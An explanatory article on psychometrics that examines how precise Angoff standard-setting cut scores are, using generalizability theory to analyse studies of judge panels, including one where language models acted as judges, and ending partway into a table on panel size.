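# Reliability of Angoff cut scores across judges, items and occasions

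## How an Angoff panel produces a cut score, and what can vary

The Angoff method sets a test's cut score, the score that separates passing from failing. It uses a panel of judges, usually people who teach or practise the subject. For each item, each judge estimates the probability that an examinee who only just deserves to pass would answer correctly. The cut score is the sum of a judge's estimates over all the items, averaged over the panel. Testing programmes in education, licensing and professional certification use the method. Cizek described it in the 1996 training module *Setting Passing Scores* as the most widely used and most thoroughly researched of the methods that start from test items.

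In his 1971 book chapter *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*, William Angoff proposed that a judge picture a "minimally acceptable person" and decide, yes or no, whether that person could answer each item. In a footnote, he offered a variation in which the judge states a probability instead, and this variation is what most people now mean by the Angoff method. Angoff credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker.

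A cut score made this way is an average of judges' opinions, so different opinions would produce a different score. The practical question is how much the two scores would differ.

### From ratings to a cut score

*A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, which Zieky and Perie wrote for the Educational Testing Service in the United States, divides setting a cut score into five steps: select the judges, define borderline knowledge and skill, train the judges, collect their judgments, and combine those judgments.

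The borderline examinee is an imagined test-taker who only just meets the standard. Zieky and Perie place this person at the point where the best performer who deserves to fail is indistinguishable from the worst performer who deserves to pass. Every later number refers to this definition, so a judge who pictures the average examinee instead is estimating something different.

Some critics doubt that judges can hold such a figure in mind. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education, on the method's use in a national assessment of American pupils, called the procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly for this reason. Cizek noted that these objections had received little empirical attention. In *Setting Cut-Scores*, a review of the method, Ricker (2006) found the evidence mixed. In one study, by Goodwin, the mean difference between judges' estimates and the observed success rates of borderline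 examinees was only 0.03, though overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out. Other researchers found judges poor at the task.

Once the borderline examinee is defined, each judge rates every item between 0 and 1 for the probability that such an examinee would answer it correctly. A judge who is uncomfortable with probabilities can imagine 100 borderline examinees and say how many would answer correctly. On a multiple-choice item, the rating should not normally fall below the chance of guessing correctly, which is .25 with four options.

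Suppose three judges rate a test of four items as follows (the figures are invented).

| Judge | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .8 | .6 | .5 | .7 | 2.6 |
| B | .9 | .5 | .3 | .7 | 2.4 |
| C | .7 | .8 | .6 | .9 | 3.0 |
| Mean | .80 | .63 | .47 | .77 | 2.67 |

Each judge's sum is the score that judge expects a borderline examinee to get, so it is that judge's cut score. The mean of the three sums, 2.67 out of 4, is the panel's cut score. Nobody can score 2.67, and Cizek rounds such figures up, so an examinee would need 3 to pass.

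Panels often add to this basic procedure. In a "modified Angoff" study, judges usually rate the items two or more times, and between rounds they discuss their ratings or look at data on how real examinees performed. Zieky and Perie suggest asking one of the highest-rating judges and one of the lowest to explain their ratings, then letting everyone revise. They also accept the median, or a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest judges, because a single extreme judge can change an ordinary mean substantially. Either alternative would give 2.6 here. Policymakers may adjust the panel's cut score before it takes effect.

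### Standard deviation and standard error

The three judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 0.31 items. That figure describes how far single judges typically stand from the panel's mean. It does not describe how far the mean itself would move with a new panel, because an average of three people is steadier than one person. The quantity for that purpose is the standard error of the cut score, the typical distance between a panel's cut score and the average over many comparable panels. MacCann and Stanley (2004), in *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging*, obtain it by dividing the standard deviation S by the square root of the number of judges n:

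S / √n = 0.31 / √3 = 0.18 items

The formula estimates how much the cut score would vary if somebody repeated the exercise many times, each time drawing new judges at random from a very large population. The estimate is rough when there are few judges. MacCann and Stanley suggest basing a confidence interval on Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples. For the three judges above, a 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.4 items on a four-item test.

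Published standard errors need checking before they are compared, because some texts use the term for the standard deviation itself. Ricker defines the standard error of the final cut score as the standard deviation of the judges' cut scores. By that definition, the standard error in the example is 0.31 instead of 0.18. The discrepancy grows with the number of judges, and with 13 judges the standard deviation is 3.6 times the standard error.

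The formula also assumes that the judges worked independently. MacCann and Stanley, who ran examinations research in New South Wales, describe a procedure in which judges first rate alone, then discuss and revise in two further stages. In some courses the judges finished with identical cut scores, so the standard deviation was zero and the formula gave a standard error of zero. That result is meaningless, because another panel could have reached a different cut score through discussion. MacCann and Stanley therefore apply the formula only to the independent first stage. Ricker counters that common training makes judges dependent on each other before they rate anything, and that asking them to revise privately after a discussion may limit the problem.

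A worked table in Cizek's module, with 13 judges, 10 items and two rounds, shows how a second round can make a panel look more reliable than it is. The cut score barely changed between rounds, from 72.6 to 73.8 per cent, but the standard deviation across judges fell from 6.90 to 4.65 percentage points. That would reduce the standard error from 1.9 to 1.3 if the formula still applied. Cizek cautions that one participant who dominated the discussion could have produced the same reduction.

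### Other judges, other items, another day

The small table also shows that the cut score depends on who is on the panel. Without Judge C the cut would have been 2.5, and without Judge B it would have been 2.8. On four items, an examinee needs 3 correct answers in either case after rounding. On a 100-item test with the same average ratings, the full panel would require 67 correct answers and a panel without Judge C would require 63. Examinees who scored from 63 to 66 would therefore pass only if Judge C were not on the panel.

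Changing the items can have a similar effect. The judges consider item 3 hard (a mean rating of .47) and item 1 easy (.80). Replacing item 3 with a second item like item 1 would raise the cut score from 2.67 to 3.0, even with the same judges holding the same standard. An easier test ought to have a higher cut score, so this is not necessarily an error. It becomes one when the cut score is applied to items that nobody rated, for example when an examinations board converts 2.67 out of 4 to "67 per cent" and uses it for next year's paper. According to Ricker, panels generally set a cut score for one form of a test at a time, whereas the psychometrician Wim van der Linden argued that the standard should refer to the universe of possible items.

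Each judge rated once, so the table doesn't show how the ratings might differ on another day. Suppose Judge B returned a month later and rated item 3 at .5 instead of .3. Judge B's sum would rise to 2.6 and the panel's cut to 2.73, with the same people and the same test. Judges may shift even within one sitting. Ricker lists tiredness, discussion and exposure to the items as things that could change a judge's idea of minimal competence. To measure such shifts, the judges have to repeat their ratings on a second occasion.

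Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, add the panel as a possible source of error, alongside the individual judges. Generalizability theory splits the variation in ratings into variance components, one for each source. Brennan and Lockwood (1980) had already applied it to Angoff ratings in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*. These sources of error affect where the cut score falls, whereas the standard error of measurement is the typical error in an examinee's own score and would remain even if every panel chose the same cut score.

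### Agreement, consistency and correctness

Judges B and C differ in severity, which is how high a judge's ratings are on average. Judge C is more severe and expects more of a borderline examinee. Differences in severity lower interjudge consistency, the agreement between judges.

Intrajudge consistency is the agreement between one judge's ratings and the measured difficulty of the items, leaving severity aside. Suppose examinees near the border answered the four items correctly at rates of .9, .6, .4 and .8. Judge B put the items in the right order of difficulty and rated three of them slightly low. Judge C rated the easiest item as the second hardest. So Judge B is lenient and consistent, and Judge C is severe and less consistent.

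A judge can also be average in severity but wrong about which items are harder. Suppose a fourth judge, Judge D, gives ratings of .5, .7, .9 and .6, which rank the items in exactly the reverse order of difficulty. These ratings sum to 2.7, close to the panel's mean, so the cut score moves only from 2.67 to 2.68. Because Judge D's total falls in the middle of the others, the standard deviation drops from 0.31 to 0.25 and the standard error from 0.18 to 0.13. The panel therefore appears more reliable by the usual formula, despite Judge D's reversed ranking. Detecting this problem requires comparing the judge's ratings with examinees' results item by item, and van der Linden's index of consistency summarizes that comparison in a single number.

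The two kinds of inconsistency also call for different responses. In *Standard Setting*, a guide for the Council of Europe on language examinations, Kaftandjieva (2004) treats a large mismatch between a judge's ratings and the data as a sign that the judge has misunderstood the task. Disagreement between judges may reflect different values and expectations. Training and discussion can reduce this disagreement, and therefore the standard error, but Kaftandjieva warns against suppressing real differences between the parties on the panel.

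Agreement among judges does not make a panel right either. If all three judges had rated every item at .9, the cut would be 3.6 and the standard error zero, but borderline examinees in the example would average 2.7. *Accuracy* in the broad sense covers both bias and random error, and *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (2020) uses the word that way. The standard error captures only random error, so it misses any mistake that every similar panel would repeat. Such mistakes are a serious possibility, since the same article started from a finding by Benton that difficulty estimates based on fewer than ten examinees can correlate better with the actual difficulties than expert judgments do.

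### Whether a true cut score exists

A panel can misjudge how hard an item is, because examinees at a given level of skill answer it correctly at some actual rate. It is less clear whether a panel can be wrong about where the border between passing and failing belongs.

Much early work on standard setting relied on what Richard Jaeger, quoted by Cizek, described as an often unstated assumption that there is a "right answer" and that the task is to find it. In 1978 Gene Glass argued that every attempt to set a standard was either plainly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. James Popham replied that a standard can be arbitrary, in the sense that it depends on judgment, without being capricious. Comparisons of methods gave Glass some support. Kaftandjieva reports that Jaeger compared 32 pairs of cut scores, each pair set by different methods on the same test, and found that the higher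 cut was anywhere from 1 to 42 times the lower.

Most specialists have since given up the idea of a true cut score. Zieky and Perie say that even perfectly selected and trained judges using a perfect method would not find one. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, which is judged by whether people followed a rational and explicit set of rules. Kaftandjieva explains that Mark Reckase keeps a narrower notion, the "theoretical cut-score" that a particular judge would set with a full understanding of the process, the test, the content and the policy. On this view, a method is good if it recovers that judge's own standard.

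Reliability still has a meaning on this view, because the standard error refers to the average over many comparable panels, which exists whether or not it is considered the true cut score. The 1999 edition of the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Ricker cites, calls for an estimate of how much cut scores would vary "if the standard-setting procedure were replicated". Fairness is one reason to want this estimate, since a candidate's licence should not depend on which of several equally qualified judges were available.

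The estimate depends on which panels count as comparable. Teachers and employers may set different cut scores because they want different things from a school-leaver, and adding more teachers will not remove that difference. Anyone who reports a standard error therefore has to say who else could have sat on the panel. Intrajudge consistency also still matters. If Reckase is right that each judge has a standard to express, ratings like Judge D's fail to express it, whatever that standard was.

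## How the error in a cut score is calculated

One way to estimate the error in a cut score is to divide the standard deviation of the judges' cut scores by the square root of the number of judges. This estimate combines differences in how severe judges are on every item with their disagreements about particular items, so it cannot be used to predict the error for a shorter test. It also leaves out error from the choice of items. Generalizability theory addresses both problems by showing how much of the variation from each source remains after the panel averages its ratings.

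### Splitting a rating into parts

In the earlier example with three judges and four items, Judge B rated item 3 at .30. The average of all twelve ratings is .667. Judge B's ratings average .067 below that, and the panel's ratings of item 3 average .200 below it. Together, these two differences would predict a rating of .40. Judge B's actual rating was .10 lower, and that remaining difference is specific to this judge on this item.

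Any rating breaks down in the same way:

rating = overall mean + judge effect + item effect + interaction

The judge effect is the judge's severity. The item effect is how easy the panel as a whole considers the item. The interaction is whatever remains, which may arise because the judge teaches the item's topic or misread the item. Without a second rating of each item by each judge, the analysis cannot separate a judge's lasting opinion about an item from a momentary slip. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, makes the same point about examinees who answer each question once.

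The variance of each effect is called a variance component. The model treats the effects as uncorrelated, so the three components add up to the total variance of a single rating.

As a percentage of the maximum score, the cut score is the average of all the ratings, and averaging shrinks the components by different amounts. A panel of n judges rating k items has n judge effects, k item effects and n × k interactions. The average of several independent effects has the variance of one effect divided by their number. Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, turns this into a rule: divide each component by the number of judges, the number of items, or both, according to which of them the component involves. For a cut score the results are:

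error variance with fixed items = judge variance / n + interaction variance / (n × k)

error variance with random items = judge variance / n + interaction variance / (n × k) + item variance / k

The standard error is the square root of either one.

Items are fixed if the cut score applies only to this test. Every panel would then rate the same items, so their average difficulty is part of what the panel is trying to estimate. Items are random if they represent a larger pool. Another test would then draw other items with a different average difficulty, which would also change the cut score. The judge-by-item interaction appears in both formulas because a new judge would bring new opinions about individual items even if the items stayed the same. Neither formula includes differences between whole panels or between days, because measuring those requires repeated panels.

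### Ten lecturers and 120 questions

Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, studied a second-year test taken by 73 students at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. The test had 120 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biochemistry and genetics. Ten teaching staff attended two one-hour training sessions, practised on five other questions and received the students' earlier grade averages. They then rated all 120 questions, knowing the correct answers but without discussing their ratings. Their cut scores averaged 69.13 per cent.

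The judges' individual cut scores ranged from 59.23 per cent for the most lenient to 81.21 per cent for the most severe. The table shows how the variance components, in squared percentage points, contribute to the error of the panel's cut score.

| Source | Variance component | Share of variance in single ratings | Divisor | Contribution to error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 52.64 | 16% | 10 | 5.264 |
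| Interaction | 209.50 | 65% | 1,200 | 0.175 |
| Items, if random | 58.94 | 18% | 120 | 0.491 |

When items are treated as fixed, the error variance is 5.264 + 0.175 = 5.439, and the standard error is 2.33 percentage points. When they are treated as random, the error variance rises to 5.930 and the standard error to 2.44 points.

The shares in the third column are a poor guide to the error in the cut score. The interaction makes up almost two thirds of the variance in single ratings, but averaging 1,200 ratings almost eliminates it. The judge component is much smaller, yet it accounts for 97 per cent of the fixed-item error variance, because averaging over more questions does not reduce a judge's overall severity.

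*Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* presents generalizability theory as a more elaborate alternative to methods based on the judges' average judgments. The two approaches give the same standard error when the items are fixed and the judges are independent. The ten judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 7.38 points, so the simpler formula gives 7.38 / √10 = 2.33. The results match because the variance of the cut scores, 54.4, already includes the judge component plus 1/120 of the interaction component. The larger model is useful when somebody wants to change the number of items or treat them as random.

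Such a calculation is a D study. Putting other numbers of judges and items into the formulas gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Judges | Items | Fixed items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 3.30 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 120 | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 120 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.44 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.71 | 3.64 |

Doubling the number of judges cuts the error by more than a quarter. Reducing the test from 120 questions to 30 barely changes the error if the questions are treated as fixed, because the judges here differed widely in overall severity. The number of questions would matter more if the judges were similarly severe but disagreed more about particular questions.

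The standard error is itself an estimate, and with ten judges it is imprecise. If judges' severities follow a normal distribution, the true standard error could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.3 points. Student's t distribution, which allows for this imprecision, gives a 95 per cent interval for the cut score of about 64 to 74 per cent. If the panel uses the median instead of the mean, the standard error should be about 25 per cent larger according to MacCann and Stanley, or about 2.9 points here.

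Before using the cut scores, Kassab and colleagues lowered each by one standard error of measurement, which took the lecturers' pass mark to 64.67 per cent. This protects students whose scores fell short through bad luck on the day. It does not correct for error in the cut score itself, since a different panel would have set a different cut score and subtracted the same amount.

These formulas, like the simpler one, require independent ratings. The lecturers rated the questions independently, but they had all attended the same training and seen the same grades. The 2.33 points therefore describe how the cut would vary among panels of similar lecturers with the same preparation. For panels that discuss their ratings, Kaftandjieva reports Ronald Hambleton's suggestion to divide the judges at random into groups and treat each group's cut score as a single observation. The standard error is then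 the standard deviation of the group cut scores divided by the square root of the number of groups. This method accounts for the dependence within each group but leaves few observations.

### When differences between items count as error

Treating items as fixed leaves the item variance out of the error, while treating them as random counts all of it. Clauser and colleagues argue that the right amount to count depends on why the ratings differ from item to item.

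A harder test should have a lower cut score, so differences in ratings between items add no error when they reflect real differences in difficulty.

If, however, next year's questions are as hard as this year's but look easier, the panel will give them higher ratings and the cut score will rise, although a borderline student would score no better than before. Some students who would have passed under the earlier cut will fail. This part of the item variance is error, and adding judges will not remove it if most judges misjudge the same questions in the same way.

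Clauser and colleagues therefore used two analyses to estimate what proportion of the item variance contributes to error. One kept the ratings as probabilities. The other first converted them to the ability scale of an item response theory model, which places examinees and items on a common scale and predicts each examinee's chance of success on each item. On that scale, a rating of .6 for an item corresponds to the ability at which an examinee would have a 60 per cent chance of answering it correctly. If a judge's ratings matched the item difficulties perfectly, every item would imply the same ability for the borderline examinee, so variation across items would reflect a mismatch between ratings and difficulties. The two analyses gave somewhat different answers, but Clauser and colleagues concluded from both that an error estimate should not simply ignore the item component.

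This argument also applies when the items are fixed because the cut score is for one test only. If the whole population of judges overestimates or underestimates how hard a question is, every panel's cut score will shift in the same direction. The fixed-item standard error does not include this bias, so a board that uses only that formula needs another check, such as comparing the ratings with examinees' results.

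In the medical examination, the lecturers' average ratings correlated at .437 with the percentage of students who answered each question correctly, which suggests that the ratings shared only about a fifth of their variance with observed difficulty. Most of the item variance could therefore be mismatch between the ratings and the questions' difficulty, although the comparison is imperfect because the percentages came from all 73 students, most of them well above the border. With 120 questions, counting the whole item component as error raises the standard error only from 2.33 to 2.44 points, and the true figure should lie between them. On a ten-question test, the same choice would raise the standard error from 2.71 to 3.64.

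### G and Φ measure how well the ratings separate the items

Many studies of Angoff panels summarise reliability with two coefficients that run from 0 to 1, the generalizability coefficient G and the index of dependability Φ (phi). Kassab and colleagues report a G of 0.738 and a Φ of 0.692 for the lecturers, but these coefficients do not support their interpretation that dependability is acceptable for pass and fail decisions.

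In generalizability theory, the coefficients G and Φ are both calculated by dividing the variance between the things being measured by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Brennan gives the example of a writing test that measures writers, where a high coefficient means that the test distinguishes well between better and worse writers. The error variance in G includes only errors that affect the writers' relative positions. In Φ, it also includes errors that raise or lower everybody's score, such as those caused by a severe marker.

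The published figures for the lecturers follow only if the test questions take the writers' place:

G = item variance / (item variance + interaction variance / n) = 58.94 / (58.94 + 20.95) = 0.738

Φ = item variance / (item variance + interaction variance / n + judge variance / n) = 58.94 / (58.94 + 20.95 + 5.26) = 0.692

So the coefficients measure how well the average ratings of ten lecturers separate easy questions from hard ones, not how far the cut score would move with ten other lecturers. They are still useful, because a panel that could not separate easy questions from hard ones would have misunderstood the task.

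Changing the variance components one at a time shows how G differs from the standard error. If the questions had been more alike, with an item variance of 20 instead of 58.94, G would fall to 0.49 and Φ to 0.43. The fixed-item error would still be 2.33 points, and the random-item error would fall slightly, to 2.37. If instead the judge variance were four times as large, the standard error would rise to 4.6 points, but G would not change because its formula omits judge variance, the largest source of error in the cut score.

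The variance components in Kassab and colleagues' paper imply that the lecturers' average ratings of the 120 questions have a standard deviation of about 8.9 points, but they report 10.92. If the larger figure is right, the item component is about 98 instead of 59 and G is about 0.82. The higher G would make the panel look more reliable, but the fixed-item error would still be 2.33 because it depends only on the ten judges' averages.

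The same difficulty affects related statistics. The Council of Europe's *Relating Language Examinations to the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (2009), a manual for examination boards, gives an invented example in which three judges rate eight items. Differences between items account for 92.6 per cent of the variance, and Cronbach's alpha, which equals G in a table like this, is 0.97. The manual cautions that these high values need not reflect good judges, since the items were chosen to differ widely in difficulty. The three judges' cut scores are 53.3, 51.0 and 57.4 per cent, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. With only three judges, a 95 per cent interval extends about 8 points either side of the mean, so the cut score is very uncertain despite the high alpha.

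The coefficients used in generalizability theory don't work for a single cut score, whichever numerator is chosen. They compare the variance between the things measured with the error in measuring them, and one cut score has no such variance. Brennan (2021), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, writes that these coefficients almost always need to be accompanied by information about error variances. In a standard-setting study, the error variance is the main result.

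### A panel of five language models

Kassab and colleagues also gave the task to five large language models. Each received the questions with their answers, the students' grade averages and the training slides, and was instructed to act as a member of the teaching staff. No model had access to the lecturers' ratings or those of the other models.

The models' average cut score was 68.94 per cent, almost the same as the lecturers' 69.13. After the same downward adjustment, the two cuts passed and failed exactly the same students. The models also agreed more closely among themselves, with cut scores from 66.18 to 72.15 per cent. The judge component was 7.12, the interaction component 136.24 and the item component 126.36. The fixed-item formula gives

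√(7.12 / 5 + 136.24 / 600) = 1.28 points

which is little more than half the lecturers' error with half as many judges. Treating the items as random raises it to 1.64, a larger increase than for the lecturers, because the models' ratings varied more from question to question. That same variation helped to produce the models' higher G of 0.823.

The figure of 1.28 is less trustworthy than the lecturers' 2.33, because dividing the judge variance by five assumes that the five judges make independent errors, and the models' errors may not be independent. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data and designs may explain part of the agreement. If training led all the models to overestimate how easy basic pharmacology is, they would all rate those questions too high. This shared error would not show up in the disagreement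 between them, and adding a sixth model with the same training would not correct it.

A formula for correlated errors shows how much this could matter. Let V be the variance of one model's cut score around the average of all qualified judges, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The variance of the average of n models is then

V × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

The disagreement among the models, however, reflects only V × (1 − ρ), so the usual calculation starts from too small a variance and then divides it by too large a number. With five models and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the true error would be about 3.1 points instead of 1.28. A correlation of 0.31 would make the models' error equal to the lecturers' 2.33. These correlations are only illustrative, since the real one cannot be determined from agreement within one panel.

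The close match with the lecturers is some evidence against a large shared error, but it is weaker than it looks. The lecturers' average is uncertain by several points, and both panels saw the same grade averages before rating, which Kassab and colleagues note may have made their ratings more similar. The lecturers' errors may also be correlated, since one person trained them all.

Each model also rated the questions only once. A language model can give different answers to the same instructions, so a single run does not show how much of a cut score is due to the model and how much to that run. If repeated runs of one model differed as much as runs of different models, the five outputs would be more like five samples from one judge than a panel of five. Running each model several times would show whether they do, at little cost.

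The models described the borderline student differently. DeepSeek identified such students by their grades, Grok by their typical mistakes, and MedGemma gave no description and worked from the difficulty of the question. Similar cut scores despite these differences could mean that the result is robust, but they could equally mean that the descriptions, which the models gave after rating the questions, had little to do with how they arrived at the ratings.

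The study would be hard to repeat because the paper is inconsistent about which models it used. It calls one OpenAI model GPT-5.2 in some places and GPT-5.4 in another. Its table of cut scores lists Med-PaLM 2 where the rest of the text has MedGemma, a different model. Kassab and colleagues recommend using language models only to aid human judges.

### How small the error should be

Most rules for how much error is acceptable in a cut score compare that error with the standard error of measurement. The Council of Europe manual reports general agreement that the error in the cut score should not exceed the standard error of measurement. It attributes a stricter limit of one half to a 1999 article by Cohen, Kane and Crooks, and a limit of one quarter to Richard Jaeger in 1991. It also cites John Norcini and colleagues for a limit of two items in a hundred, which does not refer to measurement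 error.

Kaftandjieva reports Cohen and colleagues' reasoning for the half rule: a cut-score error below half the standard error of measurement adds relatively little to the total error, and so has little effect on how many examinees are placed in the wrong category. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a cut-score error half the size of the measurement error makes the total 12 per cent larger than the measurement error alone. A cut-score error a quarter of the size adds 3 per cent, and one of equal size adds 41 per cent.

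The origin of the quarter rule is less clear. In the passage Kaftandjieva quotes from the same article, Jaeger asks only that the error be "small, compared to the standard error of measurement", and gives no fraction. The quarter may come from another passage in the article or from a later reader's interpretation. Either way, it should not be treated as an established threshold.

On the medical examination, students' scores had a standard deviation of 15.0 points and a reliability of 0.91, so the standard error of measurement was 15.0 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5 points. Rearranging the fixed-item formula gives the number of judges that each rule would require:

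judges needed = (judge variance + interaction variance / k) / (largest error allowed)² = 54.39 / (largest error allowed)²

| Rule | Largest error allowed (points) | Judges needed, fixed items | Judges needed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than the standard error of measurement | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Half of it | 2.25 | 11 | 12 |
| Two items in a hundred | 2.0 | 14 | 16 |
| A quarter of it | 1.125 | 43 | 71 |

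The ten lecturers' error of 2.33 is slightly too large to meet the half rule. Meeting the quarter rule would require a larger panel than many medical schools could assemble. It is even harder to meet when items are treated as random, because adding judges does not reduce the error from the choice of questions.

These numbers are as uncertain as the judge variance used to calculate them. Across the plausible range for the lecturers' standard error, the half rule might need as few as 6 judges or as many as 36. A panel of seven language models would also meet the quarter rule by the same calculation, so a board has to establish that its judges are independent before relying on the rule.

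Because the limit is tied to the standard error of measurement, a less reliable test makes the rule easier to satisfy. If the examination had a reliability of 0.64 instead of 0.91, its standard error of measurement would double to 9 points and the half rule would require 3 judges instead of 11. Kaftandjieva gives an example with 15 judges, an error of 1.44 points and a standard error of measurement of 8.7. The ratio is 0.17, well within the limit. She adds that a low ratio offers little support for a cut score if the test is too unreliable to classify people. The standard error of measurement also varies along the score scale. By the formula in the Council of Europe manual, it is largest near the middle, so the rule is stricter for a cut score near either end.

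Combining the two errors also hides that they affect the pass rate differently. Measurement error raises some examinees' scores and lowers others', so across a large group many of its effects on the pass rate cancel. An error in the cut score moves the pass mark in the same direction for everyone. Kassab and colleagues also used another method, based on the scores of the best students, which gave a pass mark of 68.20 per cent instead of 64.67. The difference of 3.5 points is about one and a half times the lecturers' standard error, and it changed five of the 73 students from passes to fails. A board that has its examinees' scores can count how many results would change if its own pass mark moved one standard error up or down.

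## What studies of single panels found about the number of judges

*How many raters should be used for establishing cutoff scores with the Angoff method?* (Hurtz and Hertz, 1999) contains the best-known advice on the size of an Angoff panel, which is to use 10 to 15 judges. Other researchers who analysed a single panel's ratings with generalizability theory arrived at numbers from 6 to 39. Much of that variation is due to the studies' different error targets. The rest depends on how far the judges differed in severity and whether they rated before or after talking to each other.

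### Recent graduates and item writers

The widest gap in the number of judges needed comes from two panels that rated the same 146 questions from a progress test, which samples everything a medical student should know by graduation. The first panel was eight recent graduates. Their ratings implied that 10 such judges, rating a full test of 250 questions, would set a cut score precise to within one percentage point. Later, fourteen people who wrote questions for the test rated the same questions, and their ratings implied that 39 judges would be needed for the same precision.

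The item writers differed more in severity than the graduates did. Their judge component was 1.5 per cent, nearly four times the graduates' 0.4 per cent. The number of judges needed for a given error is proportional to this component, so if the two percentages are comparable, 10 judges for the graduates correspond to about 38 for the item writers. That is close enough to 39 to suggest that both calculations had the same one-point target.

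Some of the gap could still be chance, because eight people give only a rough idea of how much graduates in general differ. If judges' severities are normally distributed, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from less than half the estimate to about four times it. The recommended number of graduates, 10, could therefore have been anywhere from about 5 to about 40.

### Fifteen specialists and 360 questions

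Park (2022), in *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, reanalysed ratings of the 2017 Korean Medical Licensing Examination. Fifteen medical specialists had rated all 360 questions, giving an average cut score of 63.5 per cent. Park sorted the specialists into four groups (medicine, surgery, preventive medicine and primary care), which made it possible to separate differences between specialties from differences within them. The variance components are in squared percentage points.

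| Source | Variance component | Share of variance in single ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Specialties | 29.9 | 14% |
| Judges within a specialty | 49.9 | 23% |
| Questions | 22.3 | 10% |
| Questions by specialties | 3.6 | 2% |
| Questions by judges, with the remainder | 109.8 | 51% |

Park concludes that specialty was the main source of error, but two labels in the published table appear to be swapped. Four specialty groups give three degrees of freedom, and the row with three accounts for 14 per cent. The row that accounts for 23 per cent has eleven, the number for fifteen judges within four groups (15 − 4). So judges differed more from colleagues in their own specialty group than the groups differed from each other.

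The published standard error, 1.43 points, is also too small. Park divides 5.54, the standard deviation of the 360 questions' average ratings, by the square root of 15. The correct numerator is the standard deviation of the fifteen judges' cut scores, which the variance analysis in the same paper implies is 8.5 points. This gives a standard error of 2.2.

Even the error of 2.2 points depends on which other panels are considered comparable. If they all had the same mix of specialties, only the choice of people within each specialty would contribute to the error, which would be 1.8 points. If the four specialties were a sample from a wider range, the error would be 3.5 points. Recruiting more surgeons would then help little, because surgery would still be only one of the sampled specialties.

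These errors are large for this examination. Its standard error of measurement was 1.99 points, so an error of 2.2 exceeds what even the most lenient of the usual rules allows. By Park's figures, lowering the cut from 63.5 to 61.5 per cent would reduce the failure rate from 9.1 to 6.7 per cent, so about 79 fewer of the 3,259 candidates would fail. With judges as varied as these, a standard error of 2 points would require 19 judges and 1 point would require 73, though Park does not recommend a panel size.

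### A panel limited by its items

In Taiwan, eleven primary-school teachers and an assistant professor set three cut scores for a national fourth-grade mathematics test. They rated 101 multiple-choice items in three rounds over three days. Between rounds they saw each other's ratings and data on how pupils had performed. Six of them, chosen at random, worked from items sorted by difficulty, and the other six did not.

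The test covered five areas, including algebra and geometry, with 10 to 40 rated items in each. A multivariate generalizability analysis can estimate separate variance components for each area, along with the covariances that show whether a judge who is severe on algebra is also severe on geometry. It treats the items within each area as random and the areas themselves as fixed, since every version of the test would cover them.

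By the final round, the standard errors for groups of six ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Ten judges were usually enough to bring the error below 2 points. But the group with unsorted items needed more than 30 judges at every level to bring it below 1.5 points.

The reason for such a jump is that part of the error did not shrink as the panel grew. The error variance for n judges has the form

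A / n + B

where A comes from the judges, including their disagreements about items, and B from the choice of items. The group with unsorted items had a standard error of about 1.7 with six judges, so A/6 + B is about 2.9. With 30 judges the error was still at least 1.5, so A/30 + B is at least 2.25. Together these figures put A at no more than 4.8 and B at no less than 2.1. Even an unlimited number of judges would leave an error of more than 1.4 points.

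By the same calculation, six judges would have an error below 0.9 points if the items were fixed. The Taiwanese analysis counted all of B as error, although Clauser and colleagues point out that part of it may reflect real differences in difficulty. This is why the analysis found more benefit from a longer test than from a larger panel, and why it recommended at least 10 judges but predicted little benefit from many more.

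### Putting the advice on one scale

*Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required* (Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin, 2008) analysed medical examinations at the University of Liverpool. The analysis covered short-answer papers judged by a modified Angoff method and papers judged by Ebel's method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance and set an expected success rate for each category. The errors in the cut scores ranged from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. A panel needed at least 10 judges to keep the error below 2 points if ratings were collected before discussion, or at least 6 if they were collected after it. Adding questions would have made little difference, which suggests that differences in judges' severity were the main problem, as they were for the Korean specialists.

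The next table compares the studies at a common target of 2 points. The spread between judges is approximate for the progress test and for Liverpool, because it is calculated from the recommended panel size and the target that size was meant to meet.

| Panel | Standard deviation of judges' cut scores (points) | Advised number of judges | Judges needed for an error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
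| Recent graduates, progress test | 3 | 10, for an error of 1 point | 3 |
| Item writers, progress test | 6 | 39, apparently for 1 point | 10 |
| Fowell and colleagues, before discussion | 6 | 10, for 2 points | 10 |
| Fowell and colleagues, after discussion | 5 | 6, for 2 points | 6 |
| Park, Korean specialists | 8.5 | None given | 19 |
| Taiwanese teachers, after discussion | About 2 or less | At least 10 | Usually 10 or fewer, counting item error |

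At this target, the panel of item writers needs the same number of judges as the Liverpool panels before discussion, although it had seemed to need four times as many as any of them. The figure of 39 judges was large mainly because the target behind it was strict. The Korean panel needs the most judges, although no one proposed a large number for it.

The target has such a strong effect because the required number depends on its square. Halving the permitted error multiplies the panel by four. Leaving item error aside, the numbers are:

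| Standard deviation of judges' cut scores | Error of 2 points | Error of 1.5 points | Error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
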